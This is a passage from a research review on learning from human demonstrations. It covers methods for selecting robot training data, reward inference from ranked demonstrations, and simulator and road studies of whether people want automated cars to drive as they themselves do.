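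As demonstrations became more varied, success at stacking cubes rose and then fell, even with a network designed to represent several strategies. With more demonstrations, the best amount of variety was lower. For a large model that had already trained on other robot data, variety in the new demonstrations only reduced success. On a real arm, success at stacking was again highest with moderate variety, while success at opening a drawer and putting a toy in a basket fell as variety increased.

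Luo and colleagues conclude that variety in demonstrations helps until the robot has mastered a task, and then hinders learning. They suggest estimating mastery from the robot's success rate after training on uniform demonstrations. This would make the idea testable, because without a measure of mastery almost any result could fit it.

### Choosing demonstrations automatically

Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of recordings by hand, so researchers have developed programs to select them. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced DemInf, which scores demonstrations by the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

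I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how unpredictable they remain once the situation is known. Suppose a cup is on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. If a demonstrator always reaches for the cup, H(A) − H(A | S) is one bit, because both actions are equally common and the cup's position determines which one occurs. The difference is zero if the demonstrator always reaches left or chooses a side by coin toss.

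DemInf compresses the situations and actions, estimates each moment's contribution from similar moments in the dataset, and averages these estimates to score each demonstration. Training on the highest-scoring demonstrations improved success on Mandlekar and colleagues' data by 5 to 10 per cent. One weakness is that DemInf may favour long pauses, because they are very predictable.

Filtering did not always help. Hejna and colleagues recorded 60 demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a pen in a cup, half of them deliberately poor. The robot trained on all 60 did slightly better than the one trained on the half that DemInf rated higher. They suggest that the network needed the extra images to learn to recognise the scene, even when the movements were bad. The difference could also be due to chance, since each robot had only 15 trials.

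Another approach estimates which demonstrations improve the robot's performance. CUPID, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), runs a trained robot and records which attempts succeed. It then estimates how giving each demonstration slightly more weight in training would affect the actions in successful and failed attempts, and keeps the demonstrations that favour success. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead estimates each demonstration's effect on how well the robot predicts held-out demonstrations. It reports success rates up to 23.2 per cent higher in simulation and 30.0 per cent higher on a real robot than with methods that score situations and actions directly.

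Demo-SCORE, from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), also uses the robot's own attempts, in this case to filter out demonstrations of strategies that work for people but not for the robot. For example, a person may be able to lift a spoon by the edge of its head, while the robot keeps dropping it. The paper recommends this filtering for the last stage of training and regards large, varied datasets as useful before that.

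Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several of these ideas under the same conditions in *CuraEval*. They used the 300 demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues' six operators had recorded for each task, and compared every selection rule with a random selection and with the full set. The table lists success rates on the square-nut task, where training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7 per cent.

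| Demonstrations kept | 75 | 150 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Most varied path shapes | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

No selection rule did significantly better than training on all the demonstrations on any task, after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Gains remain possible, since the uncertainty interval for CUPID's best result runs from 1.5 percentage points below the full set to 6.1 above. CUPID's scoring took 36 hours of computing on a graphics processor, and three repetitions ranked the demonstrations quite differently.

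Selecting for variety did the most harm. The rule in the last row, adapted from Luo and colleagues' score, took 51 of its 75 demonstrations from the two least skilled operators and only two from the two most skilled, because clumsy paths have unusual shapes. Luo and colleagues had not recommended maximising variety. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026), which introduces another way to select varied demonstrations, predicts that selecting by quality will work better when operators differ in skill.

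Some elaborate measures of demonstration quality reduce to simple ones. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) scores demonstrations by the frequencies in their movement and reports better results than with path length or jerkiness. Xu and colleagues proved that this score depends only on the number of recorded steps and the squared distances of the hand from a reference point. Shuffling the positions into a random order would not change the score, so it can't detect jerky movement. On the nut task, it ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length. Splitting a task into phases and scoring each separately doesn't seem to help. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), this approach was not the best of the methods compared on any of the three tasks.

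Reported gains also depend on how researchers test the robots. In their first round of tests, Xu and colleagues found that keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations raised success on the nut task from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent. When they ran more trials with new starting positions and reported the final version of each network instead of the best one seen during training, the apparent 10-point gain became a one-point loss. Reporting the best version can inflate a score considerably. If a robot always has an 80 per cent chance of success and researchers test it 20 times, with 50 attempts each time, the highest result will average about 90 per cent.

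### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Poor demonstrations can still teach a good reward function if someone says which are better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this idea to train agents that could outperform the best demonstration. For two trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂, the method assumes

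P(ξ₂ ranks above ξ₁) = exp(R(ξ₂)) / (exp(R(ξ₁)) + exp(R(ξ₂)))

which is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. The algorithm adjusts the reward R until it makes the given rankings likely, and the robot then looks for behaviour with the highest reward.

Suppose a novice carries a cup across a table in 30, 25 and 20 seconds, and ranks the faster runs higher. If possible runs are spread evenly between 10 and 40 seconds, a person who did not care about time would also average 25 seconds, so maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would give time no weight. The ranking, however, shows that less time is better. If each second lowers the reward by 0.2 points, a run that is 5 seconds faster has a 73 per cent chance of ranking higher under the ranking model. A robot that maximises this reward will try to finish in 10 seconds, twice as fast as the best demonstration.

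This works only if the trend continues. If the coffee spills in any run shorter than 15 seconds, the three demonstrations won't show it, and the robot will spill the coffee. The rankings also have to reflect what the person wants, and the demonstrations have to differ in quality. According to Kim and colleagues, the method does not apply to demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks, because there is nothing to rank. They add that the existing theory gives conditions under which the robot will improve on the demonstrations, but doesn't guarantee that the robot will recover the true reward.

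Brown, Goo and Niekum later removed the need for a human ranking in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their algorithm copies the demonstrator, then adds increasing amounts of noise to the copy and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This may teach the robot to avoid random errors, but if the demonstrator always carries the cup too high, every comparison starts from a copy with the same fault.

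### From copying to reward inference

Except for those on ranking methods, these experiments measured how often a robot completed a task, not whether an inferred reward matched what a person wanted. How far their results apply to reward inference depends on how the two methods use the data.

Detours should cause trouble for both imitation and reward inference. A robot that copies them travels too far, and an algorithm that infers a reward from them will underestimate how much the person cares about short paths. Pooling demonstrations from people with different aims also harms both methods. In the commuting example, hurried drivers choose drive A in 77 per cent of runs and cautious drivers in 23 per cent. If half the demonstrations come from each group, A makes up 50 per cent of the total, and an algorithm that assumes a single reward will give time and safety equal weight, which misrepresents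 both groups as indifferent between the two drives.

Different strategies for the same aim should do less harm to reward inference. The person who passes the box on the left and the one who passes on the right both stay 10 cm from its edge. If this clearance is a feature, the two demonstrations support the same reward, and the robot can plan a path on either side. But if the only feature is sideways position, the two demonstrations cancel, and the algorithm learns nothing about avoiding the box. Measurement errors that cancel across a dataset are also less serious for reward inference. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard model uses only each feature's total over all demonstrations, so opposite errors in a feature disappear.

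Selecting demonstrations is riskier for reward inference than for copying. Xu and colleagues' shortest 75 demonstrations averaged 159 steps, compared with 269 for the full set. The shorter ones are efficient examples to copy, but an algorithm with time as a feature would infer from them that the operators were in more of a hurry than they were. Steering people towards one strategy carries a similar risk. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a robot's first demonstrator poured the cereal before the milk. Their system would guide every later user to do the same, including those who prefer to pour the milk first.

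## Simulator experiments in which people rode behind replays of their own driving

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations also assumes that people want the robot to act as they do. This is hard to check with a robot arm, because someone who moves it clumsily may just be struggling with the joystick. Driving is a better test, because drivers know the controls and there are many safe ways to drive down the same road.

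Researchers test the assumption with a method called own-style replay. A person drives a route in a simulator, which records the car's movements. Later, the same person sits in the driver's seat without driving while the simulator replays the recording as an automated drive. The person also rides the same route in other driving styles and rates each one. Researchers usually don't tell participants which drive is their own, because they might otherwise defend their driving or feel embarrassed by it.

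A recording captures everything about how someone drives, including habits that nobody thought to measure. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, point out that researchers can't easily change one part of a recording, so it is hard to tell which part people liked. A recording also can't react to anything new. If the car ahead brakes at a different time than it did before, the replay can slow down for no reason or run into it. The replay also reproduces the driver's mistakes, not just their preferences.

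### Disguising a driver's own style

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues tried the method on 15 students, twelve aged 18 to 24 and three aged 30 or 31. The students sat at a table with a gaming steering wheel and pedals, facing a projection screen. After five to ten minutes of practice, they drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as joining an expressway, turning at traffic lights and parking. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on a real road and to treat the speed limits as they usually did.

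The students came back on another day and rode through six of the tasks, which the researchers had combined into four:

1. A simple lane change, in which the car ahead slows down and the student's car moves out and back in.
2. A lane change in traffic, with another car approaching fast in the next lane and a steady stream of cars to merge back into.
3. A stop at a red light followed by a left turn.
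4. A right turn at a green light without stopping.

Each student rode through every task in four driving styles: their own, another student's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded.

In a pilot study, some people recognised their own drives. One remembered stopping unnecessarily at a junction because the brake was stiff and they had pressed it too early. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the brake and steering, and disguised the replays by changing the scenery and the other cars while keeping the route and traffic conditions the same. They also shuffled the order of the tasks and styles, and avoided the phrase "driving style" when talking to participants.

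Finally, the researchers smoothed the students' steering on the expressway, because jittery steering made a drive easy to recognise. The filter reduced only the side-to-side movement within the lane, by 15 per cent in one example, and left the distances between cars unchanged. If smoothing affected the ratings, it probably made the students' own drives more pleasant, so it can't explain why anyone preferred a different style.

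### Scoring how defensively someone drives

To compare the styles, Basu and colleagues gave each one a defensiveness score. For lane changes, they measured the distance and time gap to other cars. For junctions, they measured features such as how early the driver braked, the speed on arrival and the top speed in the turn. They expressed each feature relative to the spread among the students and reversed the sign of the speeds, so that a higher number always meant more defensive driving. They averaged the features within each task, then averaged the four tasks to get the overall score.

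The right turn has only two features. Suppose the students' speed on reaching the junction averages 25 mph, with a standard deviation of 5, and their top speed in the turn averages 20 mph, with a standard deviation of 4. A student who arrives at 30 mph and reaches 22 mph in the turn is one standard deviation above average on the first feature and half a standard deviation above average on the second, so their score is −0.75.

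Thirteen of the 15 students scored between the aggressive and defensive cars overall, and two scored above the defensive car. The score weights every feature in a task equally, so someone who follows closely and turns slowly can score the same as someone who does the opposite, even though a robot would need different reward functions to please each of them.

### What the students preferred

After riding in every style on a task, the students rated each one from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would like it for everyday use. Basu and colleagues treated the style a student most wanted as that student's preferred style. Overall, the preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own (p = .012), and nine of the 15 students preferred a different style on at least one task.

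The other six therefore gave their own style the top rating, alone or tied, on all four tasks. Someone picking one of the four styles at random would choose their own on every task about once in 256 attempts. The result is less remarkable than that because ties counted, but these students clearly found some appeal in their own driving.

Most students believed they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they had rated as most like their own driving, and the defensiveness score of the style they preferred correlated closely with that of the style they thought was theirs (r = .86). But on each task 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own style, and the defensiveness score of the style they thought was theirs correlated at only .40 with that of their actual style.

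Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The ratings also fit the reverse explanation, that people who enjoy a ride assume it resembles their own driving. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a recording of how they drove would have poorly predicted the style they chose. The researchers suspected that people might not be able to demonstrate the style they want even if asked, and others have since tested this.

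The researchers compared scores to infer that the students preferred a less aggressive driving style than their own. Nobody asked the students whether their own driving was too aggressive, and most didn't recognise it when they saw it. Later summaries of the study, such as the one by Palan and colleagues, state that people want self-driving cars to be less aggressive than they are themselves, although the students did not say this.

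### How strong the evidence is

The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. It comes from about 61 comparisons, but only 15 students took part, each doing four tasks. When a student rated several styles equally highly, Basu and colleagues counted each as a separate data point. This can't have added many, unless some data were missing, because 15 students and four tasks already make 60. A bigger problem is that one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each student's four choices had been identical, the study would in effect contain 15 comparisons, and the same average difference would give a p-value of about .22. The real strength of the evidence lies between these extremes.

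The preference also depended on the task. When the tasks were analyzed separately, only the lane change in traffic and the left turn showed clear effects. On the simple lane change, the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. Several had left more room than the defensive car did, yet they preferred the defensive car. One complained that a drive left more room than they would have, when the drive was their own.

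The choice of styles on offer could explain much of the overall result. Averaged over the four tasks, the aggressive car scored −1.24 and the defensive car 0.65, while the students' own average was about 0. If the students disliked the aggressive car but didn't care which of the other three they got, they would pick the defensive car a third of the time and a student's style otherwise, so their choices would average about 0.22. This would count as a preference for more defensive driving, even though they only wanted to avoid the aggressive car. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned only which of a few options people liked best.

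The students' own drives may also have disappointed them simply because they had trouble controlling the car. Even after the researchers had adjusted the controls, many students had difficulty with a weak brake or with the way the steering returned to centre. A driver surprised by a weak brake reaches the junction faster than intended, and two of the five features in the left-turn task measure speed at or just before the junction. Part of the difference between how students drove and what they liked may therefore come from the same kind of control error that spoils joystick demonstrations. The simulator also didn't move, and Haselberger and colleagues note that people tend to drive too fast and have difficulty with turns when they can't feel the car's motion.

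### Replaying only the steering

Haselberger and colleagues removed several of these weaknesses. Their simulator had a complete car cabin on a moving platform, surrounded by a 270-degree screen. The route copied five kilometres of a real German country road with more than 30 bends, and four lorries came the other way at fixed points. Of the 42 people who started, ten dropped out because of motion sickness, so the study lost the people who were probably most sensitive to how a car moves. The 32 who finished had an average age of 29.

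After a practice drive on a different road, participants drove the test route once in dry weather and once in rain. The researchers told them this was to get to know the route, but the simulator was secretly recording them. It controlled the speed, so participants only steered. They then rode along the route in four driving styles in each kind of weather, and each replay matched the weather in which it was recorded.

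Apart from the replay, the styles came from measurements of people driving on real country roads:

- The passive style cut corners only slightly, limited its acceleration and moved about 20 cm away from oncoming lorries.
- The lane-centred style aimed for the middle of the lane as if on rails.
- The sporty style cut corners and cornered hard.

The table gives the average ratings out of ten. For stress, a higher number means a more relaxed passenger.

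| | Passive | Lane-centred | Own replay | Sporty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 8.40 | 7.92 | 7.06 | 5.80 |
| Satisfaction | 8.34 | 7.94 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Stress | 8.62 | 7.79 | 7.05 | 5.60 |
| Naturalness of control | 8.44 | 8.01 | 7.98 | 6.84 |

The passive style scored significantly better than the replay on comfort, satisfaction and stress, but not on naturalness. People seem to have accepted their own steering as natural without finding it especially comfortable. Their comfort ratings also varied more for the replays (standard deviation 2.46) than for the passive style (1.41), as one would expect, since each replay came from a different driver.

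At the end, only 18 per cent of people said they had clearly recognised their own drive, while 59 per cent had noticed some similarities and 23 per cent had noticed none. Modesty about their own driving is therefore unlikely to explain the low ratings they gave the replays.

This is better evidence than the study with 15 students that people may dislike their own driving when they are passengers, but it covers a narrower kind of driving because participants could not show what speed they wanted. The styles also differed in cornering speed as well as steering, because each had its own limit on sideways acceleration, which grows with the square of speed in a given bend. The limits were 3.90 m/s² for the passive style, 4.73 for the lane-centred one and 5.65 for the sporty one. In a bend tight enough to reach these limits, the passive style was about 9 per cent slower than the lane-centred style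 and 17 per cent slower than the sporty one. Some of the passive style's appeal may have come from slow cornering, which no participant had been able to demonstrate.

The weather results suggest that the quality of a demonstration depends on the conditions in which someone gives it. In rain, passengers were less relaxed with the passive and sporty styles but slightly more relaxed with replays of their own driving. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people had steered more carefully in the wet. The improvement was not statistically significant, but if it is real, people gave better demonstrations on wet roads than on dry ones.

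### Drivers who liked their own replay

*Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation* (Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in another moving simulator. Its 24 participants, aged 23 to 87, drove through a British town and countryside and later rode behind a replay of their own speed and steering, without being told it was theirs. They also rode with three computer drivers. Two of these, one slow and one fast, were modelled on how 35 other people had driven the same road, and the third was a conventional one that followed the centre of the lane. After each change in the road or its surroundings, a beep prompted participants to press one button if the car's behaviour felt safe, natural and comfortable, and another if it didn't.

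The replay received the fewest negative presses and the most positive ones, averaging 0.70 positive presses per situation, compared with 0.59 for the slow driver and 0.56 for the fast one. Only the difference from the fast driver was statistically significant. The researchers left the conventional driver out of this comparison because its route had no obstacles such as parked cars, which it couldn't steer around.

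The fast driver averaged 47 mph and the replays 46, so a general preference for lower speed can't explain why people liked the replays better. In town, participants gave the slow driver twice as many negative presses as the replay. Smoothness can't explain the preference either, because the replays had the jerkiest sideways movement. Participants may have liked how their own drives slowed for particular bends and passed particular obstacles.

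This result is less surprising because the slow driver kept closer to the edge of the road than the fast one, and people objected when it passed near kerbs and parked cars. Participants therefore had no option that was both slow and left plenty of room, as the defensive car in the student experiment did on most tasks. The simulator also had no other traffic, so nobody could show or judge how to follow a car or pull out in front of one.

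Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested a single manoeuvre, overtaking, more thoroughly. *Should my car drive as I do?* (2016), by Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, reported that most drivers preferred their own way of overtaking or a similar one. *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (2017), by Käthner and Griesche, gives more detail on what appears to be the same pair of experiments, so the two works should count as one piece of evidence.

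About 40 people overtook a slower car on a simulated motorway in three situations. The left lane was free in one, and in the other two a car was approaching in it at 140 or 160 km/h. Each person overtook 25 times in each situation, and the researchers picked a manoeuvre that represented how that person usually drove. They also sorted everyone's manoeuvres into four typical styles per situation. A few months later, 35 participants returned, rode through sets of three manoeuvres, and named the best and worst in each set.

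On average, people rated their own style positively in all three situations, though to varying degrees. In each situation, one typical style was rated significantly lower than the rest, and it always had strong sideways acceleration and a short safety distance. People who drove like this preferred larger gaps and gentler movements when they were passengers. Griesche and colleagues report that all participants disliked styles with a small safety margin and high acceleration.

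Most of these drivers could have taught a car to overtake by demonstrating it, except those whose demonstrations were least suitable for a car to copy.

### Younger and older drivers

Age may affect whether people find their own driving too fast or too slow when they are passengers. In *Fahrstilmodellierung im hochautomatisierten Fahren auf Basis der Fahrer-Fahrzeuginteraktion*, a German project report on modelling driving styles, Hartwich, Pech and colleagues studied 20 people aged 25 to 45 and 20 aged 65 or over. In a simulator that didn't move, participants drove a route along a country road and a motorway, then rode as passengers in a replay of that drive. About six weeks later, they rode in the same replay again and in replays of two other participants' drives. During each ride they held a lever and pressed it harder the more uncomfortable they felt, then filled in a questionnaire about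 comfort and enjoyment.

On the questionnaire, younger people tended to rate their own driving style as more comfortable than other people's, while older people tended to rate theirs as less comfortable. This difference between the age groups was statistically significant (p = .012), but the difference measured with the lever was not (p = .15). Averaged over both groups, people found their own style about as comfortable as other people's.

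Older people also preferred styles faster than their own, but only in terms of enjoyment. They enjoyed a drive more the faster it was relative to their own (r = .38), but its relative speed had almost no correlation with their comfort (r = −.01). Hartwich and colleagues suggest that older drivers go slowly and brake early to compensate for slower reactions, which they no longer need to do when the car is driving. Inferring a reward function from their driving would confuse this precaution with a preference for low speed.

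The comparison was not quite fair to people's own driving. The researchers used other participants' recordings only if they contained no mistakes, such as an accident or a missed exit, and just 16 of the 40 drives qualified. But each participant also rode behind their own drive, even if it contained mistakes, so many people compared a flawed drive of their own with two clean ones by others. If older people made more mistakes in an unfamiliar simulator, this alone could have made them like their own style less. Younger people's preference for their own style is harder to dismiss because it appeared despite this disadvantage.

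Hartwich and colleagues then put 20 younger drivers, 18 of them from the simulator study, in a real car on a closed track. The car accelerated to 30 km/h on a short straight and braked for a stop sign. It did this in the driver's own style, in a fast style and in a slow style. People found the braking less pleasant in the slow style than in the other two, and slightly more pleasant in the fast style than in their own (p = .043). Overall comfort did not differ significantly between the three styles. Some of the simulator results therefore held when people felt real forces, but a fast style involves little risk at 30 km/h with no other traffic.

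In interviews, younger and older people described much the same ideal driving style, which was brisk and smooth, with attention to the road well ahead. Hartwich and colleagues concluded that this style, perhaps with a few variants to choose from, would probably suit most people better than copies of their own driving.

### Why the results disagree

The five sets of experiments differ in nearly everything except the basic method.

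| Study | People who rode | What the replay copied | Alternatives | How people's own driving did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 15 students | Speed and smoothed steering | Aggressive, defensive, another student's | Worse than more defensive styles overall |
| Haselberger and colleagues | 32 people, average age 29 | Steering | Passive, lane-centred, sporty | Worse than the passive style |
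| Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues | 24 people, average age 44 | Speed and steering | Slow, fast, conventional | Best, but clearly so only against the fast style |
| Käthner and Griesche | 35 people | A representative way of overtaking | Four typical styles | Well, except among drivers who left short gaps |
| Hartwich and colleagues (simulator) | 20 younger and 20 older people | Speed and steering | Two other participants' drives | Well among younger people, less well among older ones |

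Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compared replays with different alternatives, and the names of those alternatives are not a reliable guide to how the cars drove. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (2026), Peng, Öztürk and colleagues warn that researchers use words such as "defensive" for quite different driving styles. Basu and colleagues' defensive car was generally slow and kept its distance. Haselberger and colleagues' passive car was defined largely by its steering, and Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues' slow car passed close to kerbs. People could reasonably have liked their own driving better than the slow car's and less than the passive car's.

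The experiments also differed in how well the replay represented the driver. Käthner and Griesche chose a manoeuvre to represent 25 attempts, so an unusual attempt was unlikely to be replayed. The other researchers replayed a single run through each situation, including any mistakes, such as a student misjudging the brake. This difference could explain why people's own driving did well in the overtaking experiments. It can't be the whole explanation, because Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues also used a single run and people liked the replay.

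Whether people prefer a more or less defensive style than their own may depend on how they drive. Suppose everyone, as a passenger, wants the car to stay two seconds behind the one in front. Someone who drives with a one-second gap will choose a more defensive style than their own, and someone who drives with a three-second gap will choose a less defensive one. Researchers studying students who mostly follow closely would conclude that people want cautious cars, and researchers studying careful older drivers would conclude that people want brisk ones, although both groups want the same gap. This fits the findings that older drivers enjoyed faster styles, that drivers with short gaps wanted longer ones, and that students preferred the defensive car even though they left more room than it did.

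Such a pattern can also arise by chance when the replay is a single run. A driver who happened to follow unusually closely during the recording will probably prefer a longer gap, because they normally leave one. Across a group, though, unusually close and unusually distant runs should roughly cancel out, so chance does not explain why one group as a whole would prefer more defensive driving.

Käthner and Griesche's results suggest that people don't all want exactly the same driving style, so demonstrations could help show what a particular person wants. They scored each style by subtracting the number of times people called it the worst from the number of times they called it the best, then dividing by the number of ratings. Scores could therefore range from −1, if everyone always called a style the worst, to 1, if everyone always called it the best. They then compared giving everyone the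 typical style that was most popular in that situation with using a formula to predict each person's favourite from how that person had driven.

| Situation | Most popular style for everyone | Style predicted from each person's driving |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane free | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Car approaching at 140 km/h | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Car approaching at 160 km/h | 0.23 | 0.48 |

The prediction did better in all three situations, especially when another car was approaching. If Käthner and Griesche developed the formula with the same 35 people they tested it on, it would do less well with new drivers. They report in their abstract that the great majority of people liked certain styles, but the most popular styles were far from universal favourites in the harder situations.

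Both sets of findings would make sense if people's preferences as passengers lay between their own driving and a common middle. In the example, the driver with a one-second gap might want 1.5 seconds, and the driver with a three-second gap might want 2.5. A car that copied each driver's gap would be off by half a second for both, as would a car that kept a two-second gap for everyone. A car programmed with the rule relating people's driving to their preferences as passengers could calculate the right gap for each driver from a demonstration, but nobody could work out that rule from demonstrations alone. Käthner and Griesche needed people to ride as passengers and say which manoeuvres they liked.

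## Studies that asked people to show, set or describe the driving they want

In the replay experiments, participants often preferred a driving style other than their own when they were passengers. This mismatch between what a person demonstrates and what they prefer when judging the result is called self-inconsistency. But the experiments did not ask participants to demonstrate how they wanted an automated car to drive, and the mismatch might disappear if people knew what their demonstration was for.

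### Asking drivers to demonstrate what they want

Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, had 42 participants drive a Mercedes S-Class on a German motorway to a turning point near Stuttgart and back. On the way out, participants had no instructions about how to drive, and the researchers did not mention the recording equipment in the boot. On the way back, the researchers asked them to demonstrate the style they would want from a car that drives itself on the motorway while they do something else.

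The researchers scored each drive from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive) by averaging four measures: top speed, the usual time gap to the car in front, the share of time with a gap under one second, and the share of time above the speed limit. An imaginary driver who never exceeded 115 km/h and kept a gap of 2.5 seconds scored 0.02, while one who reached 180 km/h, kept a gap of one second and spent most of the time above the limit scored 0.87.

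Participants averaged 0.38 when driving normally and 0.36 when demonstrating the style they wanted (p = .27). They then rode the whole route in a second S-Class that averaged 0.18. When the researchers asked afterwards which style they would choose for an automated car, allowing more than one answer, 26 of the 42 picked the style of the car they had just ridden in.

So the instruction barely changed how people drove. Given the spread of the scores, the average shift is unlikely to have been more than about 0.06, and matching the car would have taken a shift of 0.20. But the number of participants who chose the car's style, 26, is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. By the researchers' definition, 23 participants already drove much like the car, so they could choose its style without contradicting themselves. If all 23 did, only three of the other 19 chose it. Some of the 26 may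 also have ticked their own style.

Another result supports copying people's own driving. During the ride, participants rated how comfortable they felt in particular situations, from −3 to 3. Those whose own style resembled the car's gave an average of 2.26, and those who normally drove more aggressively than the car gave 1.83. The reported significance of this difference (p < .001) is unreliable because the test treated about 2,500 ratings as independent, when 42 people had given roughly 60 each. Safety ratings showed no relation to how people drove.

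The two results are compatible because a fast driver may be less comfortable in a slow car than a slow driver is, but still prefer the slow car to one that copies their own driving. Nobody rode in a replay of their own drive or in a car that drove more aggressively than they did, so the study cannot show which driving style the fast drivers would have liked best.

All the participants worked for Mercedes-Benz, though not on driver assistance, and they were rating one of the company's cars. They were also unusually keen on technology. Both facts could have led them to rate the car more favorably than other people would. A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout, started the lane changes and sometimes steered, which may also have reassured them.

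Several things could explain why the demonstrations did not change. Participants gave them before riding in the automated car, so they had to guess what they would want from it. The score also covers only speed, gaps and obedience to limits, so someone who braked more gently or changed lanes less often on the way back would have got the same score. These things seem to matter to passengers. People who did not choose the car's style rated its choice of lane at −1.21 for comfort, compared with 0.21 among those who did, and some complained that it stayed behind slower traffic when they wanted to overtake.

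### Letting people adjust the car

A person who can't demonstrate a driving style may still be able to find it by trial and error. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) gave 14 people a touchscreen to change how an automated car followed other vehicles, overtook them and took bends. They first drove a motorway route themselves in a moving simulator. Then they rode while the car drove, and could feel the effect of each setting immediately.

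The automated driving people chose was slower and smoother than their own, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left longer gaps. This was true of conservative, average and aggressive drivers. On the motorway near Stuttgart, the driving people said they wanted did not differ as clearly from their own.

Some of that difference was not the participants' choice. They could not set the car's position in the lane, and a computer usually holds a line more steadily than a person does, so the automated car would probably have been better centred whatever they wanted. The same may be true of its smoothness. The researchers also gave different instructions for the two drives, telling people to drive as they normally would in the manual one and encouraging them to look for settings that felt comfortable and acceptable in the automated one. Everyone did the manual drive first, so getting used to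 the simulator could also have contributed. The lower speeds and longer gaps are harder to explain in these ways, but the study had 14 participants and published no averages, so the size of the differences is unknown.

Shah and colleagues also report that automated preferences were often "inversely related" to manual driving, but this may not mean that the fastest drivers wanted the slowest cars. Their measure compares how each drive departs from an average, and they do not specify whether they used one average for all drives or a separate one for each condition. With a joint average, the negative result would follow from the general shift towards caution. For example, if everyone drove at 130 km/h with a one-second gap and set the car to 110 km/h with a two-second gap, every manual drive would be faster and closer than the average and every automated drive slower and more distant. The two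 would come out as exact opposites even though all the participants were alike.

In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) found no such general shift. They trained a neural network on 30 people's driving, then used it to imitate 24 others on a simulated two-lane carriageway with light traffic. Each of the 24 experienced an imitation of their own style, a more cautious version and a more aggressive one. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one.

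People who scored high on conscientiousness in a personality test tended to rate the cautious version as more competent than the imitation (ρ = .71). People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to see more competence and intelligence in the aggressive version. The overtaking experiments by Käthner and Griesche would suggest the opposite, since people who drove with short gaps in those experiments wanted longer ones. Schrum and colleagues looked at many such correlations in a small group and call the analysis exploratory. Still, their results make it doubtful that a car could please everyone by copying each person's driving and then slowing down a little.

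### Asking people in words

Questionnaires are cheaper than simulators and reach more people. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drove and then how they would want a self-driving car to drive. Six pairs of questions covered topics such as speed, lane changes and distance from the car in front. A cautious answer scored 0, a moderate one 0.5 and an aggressive one 1. The average score was 0.482 for people's own driving and 0.381 for the car.

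Men and women described their own driving in fairly similar terms, scoring 0.497 and 0.470, but women wanted a gentler car than men did, at 0.336 compared with 0.439. The researchers suggest that women expected a gentler car because they drove more gently themselves. That can't be the whole reason, since the difference between the sexes was nearly four times as large for the car as for their own driving.

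People who distrusted self-driving cars, or were neutral about them, wanted one that drove less aggressively than they did. Among those who trusted them, the difference was not statistically significant. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that people who trust self-driving cars want one that drives as they do, but the lack of a significant difference does not prove this. Their test also treated the scores for people's own driving and for the driving they wanted as if they came from different people, which makes a real difference within each person harder to detect.

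Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, measured the effect of trust more precisely. Their 103 French-speaking participants read short descriptions of someone in a partly automated car, on different roads, in clear weather or heavy rain, and in light or heavy traffic. For each scene, they said how fast they would want the car to drive and how fast they would drive themselves. The researchers told them to assume nobody would be fined for speeding.

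| Road and weather | Own speed (km/h) | Speed wanted from the car (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear | 128.5 | 125.2 |
| Motorway, heavy rain | 107.2 | 103.5 |
| Secondary road, clear | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Secondary road, heavy rain | 75.3 | 72.4 |

On average, people wanted the car to drive about 3 km/h slower than they would, and to slow down for rain by almost the same amount as they would. A robot that had watched them drive with and without rain would therefore have learned most of what they wanted. But people varied a lot: on a clear motorway with little traffic, the speed they wanted from the car averaged 2.6 km/h below their own, with a standard deviation of about 10 km/h, so a fair number probably wanted the car to drive at least as fast as they would.

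Trust explained part of that variety. With trust in automated cars rated from 1 to 5, the best-fitting line was

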